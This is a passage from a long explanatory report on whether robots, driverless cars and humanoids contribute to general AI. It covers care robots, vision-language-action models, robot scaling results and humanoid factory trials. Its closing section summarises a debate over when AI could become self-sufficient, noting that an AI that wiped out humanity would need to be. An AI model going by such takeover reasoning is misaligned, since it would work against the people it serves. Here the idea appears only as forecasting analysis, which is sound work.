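The causes are harder to separate after 2022. The popularity of chat assistants gave companies a reason to train larger models and extend them to images and speech. Companies also learned from users' questions where the models were weak, and could use the conversations as training data. But the supply of text and computing power also grew, and programmers became important customers. The record fits the view that text made the first models broad and that demand for chat then helped pay for broader ones, but we can't tell from it how much that demand contributed.

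If this is right, chat mattered because of the range of questions people asked. A search engine that wrote its answers as short articles would need almost as much breadth but would hardly need to understand the person asking.

### What does care work add?

Nursing, childcare and elder care combine conversation with physical work. In *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso point out that the Turing test measures only verbal ability, which has little to do with the movements a robot needs. They argue that robots and people can work closely together only if they understand each other, and that a robot must gain this understanding through its own experience. They therefore propose starting with "baby" robots and having human companions educate them. They estimate that both this approach and its rival, building robots on foundation models,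 are decades from practical use, but they offer no measurements to support the estimate.

Helping a frail person out of bed shows why combining physical work with conversation is hard. A nurse explains what is about to happen, feels the patient stiffen, stops, and asks whether it hurts. A patient who is plainly in pain may say "no" to avoid being a nuisance. The nurse has to interpret the words and the movement together, quickly, while still holding the patient.

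The robots in actual trials have done much simpler things. Wendy Moyle and colleagues, in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (2017), tested Paro, a furry robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when people touch or talk to it. The trial included 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, another had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third had only usual care. People looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. Both seals had some effect on mood compared with usual care, but a standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the groups. Paro can hold people's attention without understanding anything they say. ELIZA's success with some interrogators is similar.

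Robots that do physical care have to fit into a busy routine. In *Inside Japan’s long experiment in automating elder care* (2023), the researcher James Wright describes watching staff at a Japanese care home try out several robots. Staff gave up on Hug, a machine for lifting residents, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left them less time with the residents. Another robot, Paro, also made extra work because one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it. We can't tell from one home what later robots will achieve, but a device can succeed at its own task and still make the whole job slower.

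Even if a later robot could do all of this as skilfully as a nurse, a hospital would need more than a good demonstration to trust it. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, robots would have to work 3 million hours without seriously injuring anyone to show with 95% confidence that they cause such an injury less than once in a million hours. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take just over a year to reach that total.

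Consent is a separate problem. A man with dementia who refuses a bath may be frightened or in pain, or he may simply not want one. A carer has to decide whether to wait, try another approach or respect the refusal, and the law may require someone to assess whether he can make the decision himself. A robot might be good at predicting which approach would get him into the bath, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that an AI could be very good at changing his mind. But a confused person's agreement doesn't necessarily give the robot the right to proceed, and this matters more if the robot is very persuasive.

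Someone must also be accountable for mistakes in care. A nurse who drops a patient or ignores a refusal can lose her licence, and her employer can be sued. A robot can't be penalised in this way, so responsibility falls on the manufacturer, the hospital or a member of staff. A hospital may therefore keep a nurse in the room even if the robot makes fewer mistakes than she does, which removes much of the saving. For this reason, slow adoption of care robots would be weak evidence that machines lack the necessary intelligence.

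Care work is still one of the hardest tests of general intelligence among ordinary jobs. A childminder may have to help a choking child, respond to a lie and find a missing shoe within ten minutes, and the choking child can't wait for remote help. Children also can't be standardised like factory parts. But in care homes and hospitals, machines can carry laundry, deliver medicines and raise an alarm when someone falls, while staff do the lifting, comforting and deciding. This reduces the staff hours needed and leaves the work that might require general intelligence to people.

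## Have robots and cars contributed to general AI, or borrowed from it?

A job that needs little general intelligence can still help to produce it, as text prediction did. If robots and cars have contributed to general AI in the same way, their methods or data should have improved AI at other kinds of work. Since about 2021, they have borrowed more from general AI than they have contributed to it. Robot builders and car companies have taken models trained on text, pictures and video from the web and adapted them to physical work.

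### Why did OpenAI close its robotics team?

In 2019 OpenAI demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network moved the fingers. OpenAI trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, constantly changing details such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers so that the network would treat the real hand as one more variation. This method needs no human examples, because the simulator can generate as much training data as the available computers allow.

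OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had spent most of his time at the company on robotics, revealed this the next year in a podcast interview, Gradient Dissent's *What could make AI conscious?* He said that "we can make a gigantic progress whenever we have access to data" and that a lack of data had held robotics back (VentureBeat, *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*). The team had expected to go very far with data it generated itself. Zaremba still believed in the approach, but he thought that "from the perspective of AGI" some components were missing (Oitzman, 2021, *OpenAI abandons robotics research*).

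OpenAI wanted general AI and had a successful robotics team, but concluded that it could make faster progress without it. This was one company's decision about where to spend its money, and it doesn't prove that robotics is a dead end. OpenAI turned to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it used to make GPT-3 follow instructions.

Robotics had contributed something to those methods. OpenAI trained the hand with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues later used the same algorithm on GPT-3. An early experiment in learning from human feedback also used a simulated robot, which learned to do a backflip from people's choices between pairs of short video clips.

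These are perhaps the clearest contributions robotics has made to general AI. However, they came from simulated robots, which need no factory or customers, and Atari games were about as useful to the researchers. This work shows that robot control was a convenient problem for testing algorithms, but not that building useful robots leads to general AI.

### How does a vision-language-action model work?

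Roboticists began using language models and models that connect language with images in 2021 and 2022, according to the review *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026). Recordings from robots were still scarce, so most of the training examples came from elsewhere, including captioned images from the web.

In 2023 Google researchers introduced two systems that used web-trained models to control robots. PaLM-E fed camera images and robot readings into the language model PaLM, which produced a plan in words that separate software carried out step by step. RT-2 produced the movements itself. It split each movement into parts, such as the change in the gripper's height, rounded each part to one of 256 values and wrote the values as a string of numbers. This let the model output movements the same way it output text. The researchers called RT-2 a vision-language-action model (VLA), a term still used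 for models of this kind.

*π0.7*, for example, a recent VLA from the start-up Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is built on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned from the web to answer questions about pictures. This pretrained part, called the backbone, learned from pictures of many fridges and cups before it was given any robot data.

The backbone receives pictures from up to four cameras, including a few earlier frames from each. It turns the pictures into the same kind of lists of numbers it uses for words. The instruction and the robot's joint positions enter in the same form, so the model can process everything together.

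A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the results to produce the next 50 movements at once. Most of the company's robots move 50 times a second, so each set covers one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then replaces the rest with a new set based on fresh pictures.

RT-2 chose from a fixed list of values, but the action expert produces exact ones using a method called flow matching. Suppose the right position for a joint is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a random number generator gives −0.2. In training, the network receives a blend of the two, *τ* × 0.8 + (1 − *τ*) × (−0.2), for various values of *τ* between 0 and 1. It learns to predict the random value minus the right one, which here is −1. In use, the right value is unknown, so the network starts from the random number and subtracts a fraction of its prediction at each step. With ten steps and perfect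 predictions, it subtracts −0.1 ten times and moves from −0.2 to 0.8.

The randomness is useful because there is often more than one good movement. If people sometimes reach around a bottle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that predicted the average would knock the bottle over. Different random starting points let the model produce a movement to one side or the other.

The training examples are mostly recordings of people teleoperating robots. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of log *π*(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*), where *π* is the probability the model assigns to the person's movements *a*, given the camera and joint readings *o* and the instruction *ℓ*. Flow matching only approximates this. A language model trains the same way, with the next word in place of the next movement.

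"Clean the kitchen" is too vague to determine a movement, so Physical Intelligence's models can first write a smaller task, such as "pick up the plate", and then choose movements for it. The newest version can also use a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A second model makes these pictures, and it too began as a general image generator. *HuGe* (2026) describes how some other developers start from models that predict video rather than answer questions, but these models also did most of their learning outside robotics.

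### How do car companies use general models?

Waymo and Google DeepMind both belong to Alphabet, which makes borrowing easy. In October 2024 Waymo researchers presented EMMA, a driving model built on Google's Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and a route instruction and outputs the car's future positions as text, much as RT-2 does with movements. It was a research model and could not use lidar, the laser sensors Waymo's cars use to measure distance. That month Waymo (2024) quoted its head of research, Drago Anguelov, who wanted to combine ideas from self-driving cars with "innovation in generative AI".

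By the end of 2025, Waymo had put one large model at the centre of its work, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The Waymo Foundation Model supports the software that drives the car, the simulator in which that software practises, and a "critic" that grades the driving. Waymo says that large "teacher" versions of the critic produce training examples for smaller "student" versions, which then search driving records for problems.

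Waymo (2026) built a newer simulator by adapting Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. The simulator can simulate a car encountering an elephant or a tornado, which Waymo credits to the "strong world knowledge" Genie 3 gained from an extremely large and varied set of videos, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

This could help because a model trained on enough video could simulate rare events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, provided it depicts them accurately. Waymo's own data still matter, since the simulator also has to produce lidar readings, which ordinary videos don't contain. But the ability to simulate unfamiliar events came from general AI.

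### What do robots learn from the web and from each other?

One way to measure borrowing is to remove a source of data, train the model again and see what it can no longer do. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) did this in *π0.5* with two-armed robots on wheels that tidied kitchens and bedrooms they had never seen. The researchers had only about 400 hours of recordings from such robots. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including arms fixed to tables, robots in laboratories, and questions about images from the web. They tested each version of the model on four chores in mock homes, ten times each.

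Removing the recordings from fixed arms in other homes made the model significantly worse, as did removing those from laboratory robots. Removing both made it worse still. Without the web data, its performance on the four chores showed no statistically significant change, but the robot was worse at picking up kinds of object that were missing from its robot data and at choosing the next step of a chore. So a model seems to learn from robot data how to move, and from web data what things are and what people usually do with them.

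This experiment understates how much the robots borrowed from general AI. Even the version without web data started from a backbone trained on web data, so Black and colleagues measured only the value of adding more during robot training. But when they let GPT-4 choose the steps, it did worse than every other method they tested. A general model was a good starting point for their robot, but it needed robot data to plan well.

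Skills may also carry over from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with small, light robot arms, but never with a pair of much larger and heavier industrial arms. Its newer model folded shirts with the large arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded in 80.6%. People using the small arms usually tilted the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, but the model gripped from above, which suited the large arms better. The comparison covers only first attempts, and the operators would probably have improved with practice.

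Ai and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the data matters separately from the amount. They trained one version of the model without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version was much worse at short tasks that neither had been trained on. At least within robotics, this matches Ngo's suggestion that a wide range of environments favours general methods over memorised ones.

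Recordings of people can also help robots. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that a model could learn from these recordings only after training on enough different robots, places and tasks. The recordings then nearly doubled its performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings.

Academic groups have also found that skills can transfer between robot bodies, mostly in simulation. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained one controller on about a thousand simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) tested robots that follow directions in everyday language through buildings. A model trained with a higher camera failed almost completely on a four-legged robot about half a metre tall. In a separate comparison,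 models trained on humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots together did best on all three types.

Transfer between robots makes a general robot model cheaper to adapt to each new job, so fewer jobs are needed to pay for it, which strengthens the demand from robotics. But these experiments tested the models only on controlling robots, so they don't show that robotics is a source of general AI.

### Do robots have their own scaling laws?

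Language models improved predictably as developers gave them more data and computing power. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports a similar pattern for robots. The start-up had 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week.

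It trained models on different amounts of these data, adapted each to the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured their error in predicting the next movement. The error followed a power law, *L*(*D*) = (*D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*)^*α*, where *D* is the amount of data, and *D*<sub>c</sub> and *α* are constants for each set of tasks. If *α* were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would cut the error by about 21%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Even if the error falls steadily as data are added, collecting enough to make a robot reliable can therefore be very expensive.

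Low prediction error also doesn't guarantee success, because a robot can drop a plate with one bad movement. Generalist AI therefore ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more early training again led to more successes. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required both the full early training and more than 550 hours of recordings of the particular tasks.

The company also found that models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 7 billion kept improving. It compares this with Moravec's paradox, because researchers had seen language models stall in this way only at around 10 million parameters. Movement may need a larger model than reasoning does, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two kinds of model learned from different data and were measured in different ways.

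Its successor borrows less from general AI. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* describes a model that the company trained from scratch on half a million hours of physical data. People recorded the movements while wearing pincers on their hands, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). The company admits that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks". If models like this perform better than models trained on web data and adapted for robots, robot builders will depend less on general AI. Robotics would then have its own foundation models, but that alone would not improve a system that writes software or reads contracts.

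### What can Google's latest robot models do?

Google DeepMind has built its robot models on its general ones from the start. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest versions on 30 July 2026. The first Gemini Robotics models used Gemini 2.0, as an earlier post by Parada explains. Version 1.5 was also built on the Gemini family (Google DeepMind, 2025).

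Gemini Robotics 2 consists of three models. The main VLA can control a whole humanoid robot, including its legs and five-fingered hands, and the company shows it tying knots and putting a watering can on a shelf. A reasoning model, ER 2, monitors the scene, plans tasks that last several minutes and sends instructions to the main VLA. A smaller VLA runs on the robot's own computer. Developers can adapt it to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

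The announcement gives no success rates for the main VLA. For the smaller one, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports tests on two robots that were not in its original training. With the most training data, it succeeded in 53.3% of attempts on one robot and 75.6% on the other, compared with 6.7% and 33.3% for the previous version. This is a large improvement, but the new version still failed nearly half of its attempts on the first robot. The company also warns that the model has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those it was trained on.

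The reasoning model has improved at some tasks but is still mediocre at others. When shown a video of a robot at work, it identified which fifth of the task a frame came from 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) attributes the model's better answers to spatial questions to Gemini's general progress with images and other media, which makes this another case of general AI improving a robot model.

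Parada calls the release a milestone "on the path toward solving AGI in the physical world". That is true by definition if general AI must include physical work. Otherwise, we would need to know whether Gemini also became better at non-physical tasks.

Google DeepMind, Physical Intelligence and Generalist AI all measured their own models, on tasks and robots they had chosen. Some of their methods are careful, such as the blind comparisons and the removal of equal amounts of data. But outsiders can't tell how many other tasks the developers tried. Even the developers may not know which tasks are new to a model. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is too large for them to be certain. They put the success rate at 60–80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% on familiar tasks. An independent test would use homes, objects and chores that the developer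 had not seen in advance.

### Has robot data made AI better at anything else?

Several groups have tested models on tasks outside robotics before and after robot training, mainly to find out how much they forget.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports the largest loss. After one small model, Qwen3-VL, trained only on robot movements, its score on a test called POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture, so guessing would score about 50%. The near-zero score suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so we can infer little from it about how much the model could still see.

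*A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that a model kept most of its earlier abilities when researchers mixed ordinary questions about images into its robot training.

| Test | Before robot training | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| ERQA (reasoning about physical scenes for robots) | 47.3% | 41.0% |
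| CV-Bench-2D (counting and positions in a picture) | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| CV-Bench-3D (depth and distance) | 92.6% | 87.6% |

The drop in ERQA is the most surprising, because that test is about the physical situations robots face. Scores on ERQA and the test of depth both fell by at least five points, but they would probably have risen if handling objects improved a model's general understanding of space. Conversely, *Vlaser* (2025) found that better scores on tests of reasoning about physical scenes may not make a model much better at controlling a robot. Describing a scene and acting in it seem to be partly separate skills, at least in these models.

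Researchers disagree about how easily training can prevent these losses. *StarVLA* (2026) reports that a model can forget visual and language skills within thousands of training steps if it learns only from movements, and that mixing in other data counteracts this. In *TwinBrainVLA*'s experiment, an equal mixture of robot data and questions about images did not prevent the losses. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model whose training material contained only 3.4% general data, included partly to preserve what the model already knew.

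*Actions as Language* (2025) had more success by describing movements in ordinary words and training only a small set of added parameters. Its model lost little of its ability to answer questions about images. The same researchers found that π0.5 scored much lower on most of these tests, even though Physical Intelligence had mixed web data into its training. This was an outside test of π0.5, but the group was promoting its own method, and the test did not involve controlling a robot.

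None of these experiments shows a gain outside robotics, but they are weak evidence that robot data could never produce one. The researchers took finished general models, most of them small, and turned them into robot controllers. Training a model intensively on any narrow task can make it forget other skills. If a model forgot algebra while learning to write poems, that would not prove that poetry is useless to general AI. Model size may also matter. The 2023 paper "PaLM-E" reported that the largest version of its model kept far more of its language ability than the smaller ones.

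A better experiment would add robot data during a general model's initial training. Developers could train two identical models, giving one a large set of robot recordings and the other an equal amount of ordinary video, and then test both on mathematics, programming and questions about everyday physics. If the two models did equally well, the robot data would have added nothing beyond what ordinary video provides. If the model trained on robot data did better on tasks unrelated to robots, that would be good evidence that physical work can contribute to general AI.

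## Do humanoid robots change the argument?

Factory owners and taxi companies have avoided much of the need for general intelligence by changing the work or building a special machine for it. Humanoid robots are supposed to make both unnecessary. A humanoid would take over a person's job in the same room and with the same tools, then move on to a different job. A robot built for a single task could probably do without legs or complicated hands, so these are worth paying for only if the robot can do many tasks. If humanoids sell on that basis, they will create much more demand for generality than welding arms or driverless taxis do.

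### Why build a robot in human shape?

Most workplaces are built for people. Most car plants have passages, working heights and handles that suit a human body, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, and rebuilding a plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machine. A humanoid could in principle work there without any rebuilding.

Another argument for humanoids is scale. The head of Figure, an American company that makes them, says the choice is between millions of types of robot and "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". This is the economic case for foundation models applied to hardware, and mass production would also make each robot cheaper.

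The human form might also make training data easier to collect. Figure says that because its robots see and move much as people do, they can learn from ordinary videos of people. Tesla collects data for its humanoid, Optimus, by having workers fold T-shirts and pick up objects while wearing five cameras on a helmet and backpack.

These companies are describing their own products. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that Optimus could generate $30 trillion in revenue. Brooks, the companies' best-known critic, also has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. He complains that investors ask him why he bothers when humanoids will soon take most jobs.

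Small factories offer a more modest version of the case. A fixed arm can load a part in about 10 seconds, but City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* explains that it can't adapt directly when the factory changes its tools, so people still load parts by hand where processes change often. This gap in the market is a reason to buy an adaptable robot, but a pair of arms on a wheeled base might fill it just as well as a robot with legs.

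### Why does Brooks think humanoids won't learn dexterity?

Brooks answered the humanoid companies in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He agrees that humanoids make sense only if they can use their hands about as well as people do, but he argues that they can't learn to do so from videos of people.

Robot hands have changed little since the mid-1960s, when engineers developed the parallel-jaw gripper. It has two fingers that move together and apart, and it is still the most common kind of robot hand. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks writes that none has been strong, tough and durable enough for industrial work.

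His main argument is that machine learning lacks good data on touch, because nobody has developed a good way to record it, send it to someone else and replay it. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but in each case engineers had already found a good way to record the relevant information. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras and writing likewise preserve enough for a distant person to understand a scene or a message. By contrast, a video of a hand holding an egg looks almost the same whether the grip is gentle or nearly hard enough to break the shell.

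Brooks supports this with research on human touch. Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped a match, failed to pick it up from the table and took about four times as long, though she could still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger.

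The match experiment shows that touch makes the hand much faster and surer, although the woman could still light the match without it. But she had years of practice with normal fingers, whereas a robot trained on video would have to learn the task without ever having felt a match.

Brooks also doubts that robot makers are training for the right thing. Most robot controllers learn which movement to make in response to current sensor readings, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Some newer models come closer to this by choosing a smaller task before choosing movements.

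Brooks's other objection is that humanoids fall over. Today's walking robots keep their balance with powerful motors, and when one falls, its metal legs can swing fast enough to injure someone. Small humanoids seem safe, but a robot twice as large in every dimension weighs eight times as much, and he calculates that moving it takes at least eight times the energy. The energy released in a fall depends on weight times height, so it increases 16 times. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it is walking, which would rule out most care work.

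He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but they will have wheels, any number of arms and simple grippers.

### How good are the replies?

One reader objected to the essay by pointing to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and well below what factory work or nursing requires. He gave the example of reaching into a bag without looking and pulling out the right object.

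Another reader argued that a machine can replace touch with other sensors, such as infrared, ultrasound or accelerometers, much as driverless cars use lidar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Brooks didn't object. He said he was arguing only against Tesla's and Figure's proposal to use ordinary cameras as the sole source of data. This makes his essay much less pessimistic than its title, because a company could keep building humanoids and train them on more than video.

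The most interesting objection is that enough video might make up for missing touch, since language models became fluent without any direct contact with what their words refer to. The reader who suggested this acknowledged that language models had the whole internet to learn from and that no such collection exists for dexterity.

A commenter who seems to work for Agility Robotics, a maker of walking robots, wrote that factories can handle safety by keeping humanoids in separate work areas, as they do with other robots. He called 24 months a conservative estimate of when an industrial robot will be safe enough to leave those areas. If he is right, that should happen by about the end of 2027. Separate work areas are sensible, but they weaken the case for a human shape, because part of that case is that the robot can share a space with people.

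Later results support both sides. Physical Intelligence's experiment showed that video of people can improve a robot's skills, at least when the model has already trained on many robots. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* reports that the best robot hands now match or exceed the dexterity of human hands. If so, hands have improved faster than Brooks expected. But Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics laboratory at New York University, says in the same article that these hands are less sensitive than human ones. A person can find a single grain of sand by touch. Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer quoted in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), says that tightening a screw is still hard for humanoids, because they have to line up the thread and adjust the angle if the nut is slightly irregular.

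### Who is buying humanoid robots?

Humanoid robot shipments are growing very quickly from a low base. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 worldwide, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), while another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026). For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's count of nearly 25,000. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

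These numbers are still small next to the 600,000 ordinary industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. They are also well below some of the industry's targets. AgiBot, the largest maker, expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach even the low end of that range, it would have to ship more robots in the last quarter than the whole industry did in the first half of the year.

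Most of these robots are not doing jobs that people used to do. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. About 19% were for services such as guiding visitors, 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. The last two groups add up to about 4,000 robots. TechNode puts the share for industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, but the commercial uses may well include robots rented out to dance.

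Services produced most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of the year, and that factory and logistics robots are still at the proof-of-concept stage. A robot that greets visitors needs to look attractive and converse a little, but it needs hardly any dexterity.

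Much of the money spent on humanoids comes from the Chinese state. Chinese authorities spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related products in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier, according to cash.ch's *Tech-Unternehmer*. IDC put worldwide humanoid revenue at about $440 million for all of 2025. A company can therefore sell many robots before any of them saves a customer money, so shipments are a poor measure of how much the market will pay for generality.

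### What work do humanoids do?

Factories have given humanoids narrow jobs, as these examples show. Most of the figures come from the robot makers or their customers.

| Robot and job | Record | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, inserting sheet-metal parts at BMW in Spartanburg | 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours | One part every 50 seconds |
| Leju's Kuavo, loading parts at the bearing maker ZhaoFeng | 60,000 parts, over 98% success | 35–40 seconds, compared with 15 for a skilled worker |
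| Aitu's robot, separating pieces of fabric | 97% success with one fabric and product type | 20–30% of a worker's efficiency |
| G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | In use on a production line | As little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker |

Centrum.cz reports that the BMW robot did the same operation for eleven months in an area prepared for it, while the people around it switched between tasks and dealt with problems. This was useful evidence of endurance but not of generality. Renault, which already has 11,000 conventional robots, plans to have ten humanoids at the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, though it says human dexterity and quick decisions are irreplaceable.

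ZhaoFeng's robots seem to have worked very little. City News Service reports that 15 of them accumulated about 1,000 hours in a year. If that is their combined total, each robot worked for about 67 hours, less than two working weeks. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, they averaged only four parts an hour each, far below the stated speed. They also needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

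A slow robot can still be worthwhile because it can work at night. At 37.5 seconds a part, a Kuavo running round the clock, without stopping for charging or repairs, would do in a day what a skilled worker does in 9.6 hours. Aitu estimates that its robot would pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Centrum.cz reports that nobody has yet publicly demonstrated such a payback on a factory line.

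Long runs without human help would be strong evidence of progress. Xinhua reports that in one trial at an electronics maker, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By the rule used earlier for driverless cars, eight error-free hours show with 95% confidence only that errors happen less than once every 2 hours 40 minutes on average. Which trials a company publishes also matters. 潮新闻 reports that the carmaker Zeekr sent its humanoids back to the laboratory for adjustment after factory training, and that manufacturers turned down the newspaper's repeated requests to see such robots at work.

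More encouragingly, AgiBot needed about four months to set up its first workstation at one factory but only one to two weeks for each copy, according to the Shanghai government. If AgiBot could set up new kinds of task as quickly as these copies, the robots would be approaching the generality their makers promise.

### How much do people still control the robots?

People train many humanoids by operating them remotely. At a centre in Liuzhou with more than 100 robots, a dozen trainers wear headsets and guide some of the robots through tasks such as packing noodles. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in 50 attempts and a novice one in 300, according to Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). A centre in Beijing has nearly 200 human teachers for 100 robots, according to China Daily's *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* These robots increase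 the amount of human work, at least for now.

The industry has about 500,000 hours of good training data and may need 100 million, according to estimates in TV Azteca's *Hacen Kung-fu pero fallan en las fábricas*. If 10,000 robots each recorded eight usable hours a day, they would close the gap in about three and a half years, but it would take far longer at Liuzhou's success rates.

Remote control also makes it hard to judge robots in paid work, because a success rate means little unless we know how often a person took over. Hindustan Times reports that Tau Robotics brings a humanoid to homes in San Francisco to clean for $60 an hour. The visits also give the company training data, so it may be willing to provide them at a loss. The visits show that some people will let a humanoid into their home, but not that it can run a household alone.

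### Are humanoids cheap and durable enough?

The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan, or about $23,000. Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, has said that machines doing real physical work might at best become about four times cheaper, and Unitree's average price has already fallen by almost that much. But the average may have fallen partly because Unitree sold more small robots, which do little heavy work. Righetti gives a fairer comparison, between a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s and an equivalent that now costs about $50,000.

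A complete factory system costs considerably more, between 2.2 and 4.9 million Czech crowns (roughly $100,000 to $230,000), according to an estimate cited by Centrum.cz. Repairs add to the cost. Reflex, a New York company, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends every two seconds would reach that number in about 15 months of continuous work. Reflex's robot has pincers and a wheeled base, so the meaning of "humanoid" is already changing as Brooks predicted.

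### Could AI survive without people?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become self-sufficient, which would demand much more of robots. Cotra works at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra would call AI systems self-sufficient if, after every human died, they could run the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots they depend on, and keep increasing their own numbers. She chose this milestone because it is fairly concrete, and because an AI that wiped out humanity would need to be self-sufficient to survive.

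Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, and his median estimate is 50 years. Both are forecasting self-sufficiency rather than general AI. A single robot that could do any human job would satisfy most definitions of general AI, but self-sufficiency requires an enormous number of them. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but lacked the bodies.

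The main disagreement is about why today's humanoids aren't useful. Cotra suspects that their software limits them more than their hardware, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better software could make existing robots useful very quickly. Some recent evidence supports this view. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's Astra, a general model not designed for robots, can learn to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm. However, painting a picture leaves much more room for error than repairing a power station.

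Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. He mentions the sensitivity and precision of the human hand, but considers energy use, reliability and repair costs even more important. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week would be uneconomic even if it could do everything a person can. He also points to Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that already worked well six years ago but still aren't everywhere.

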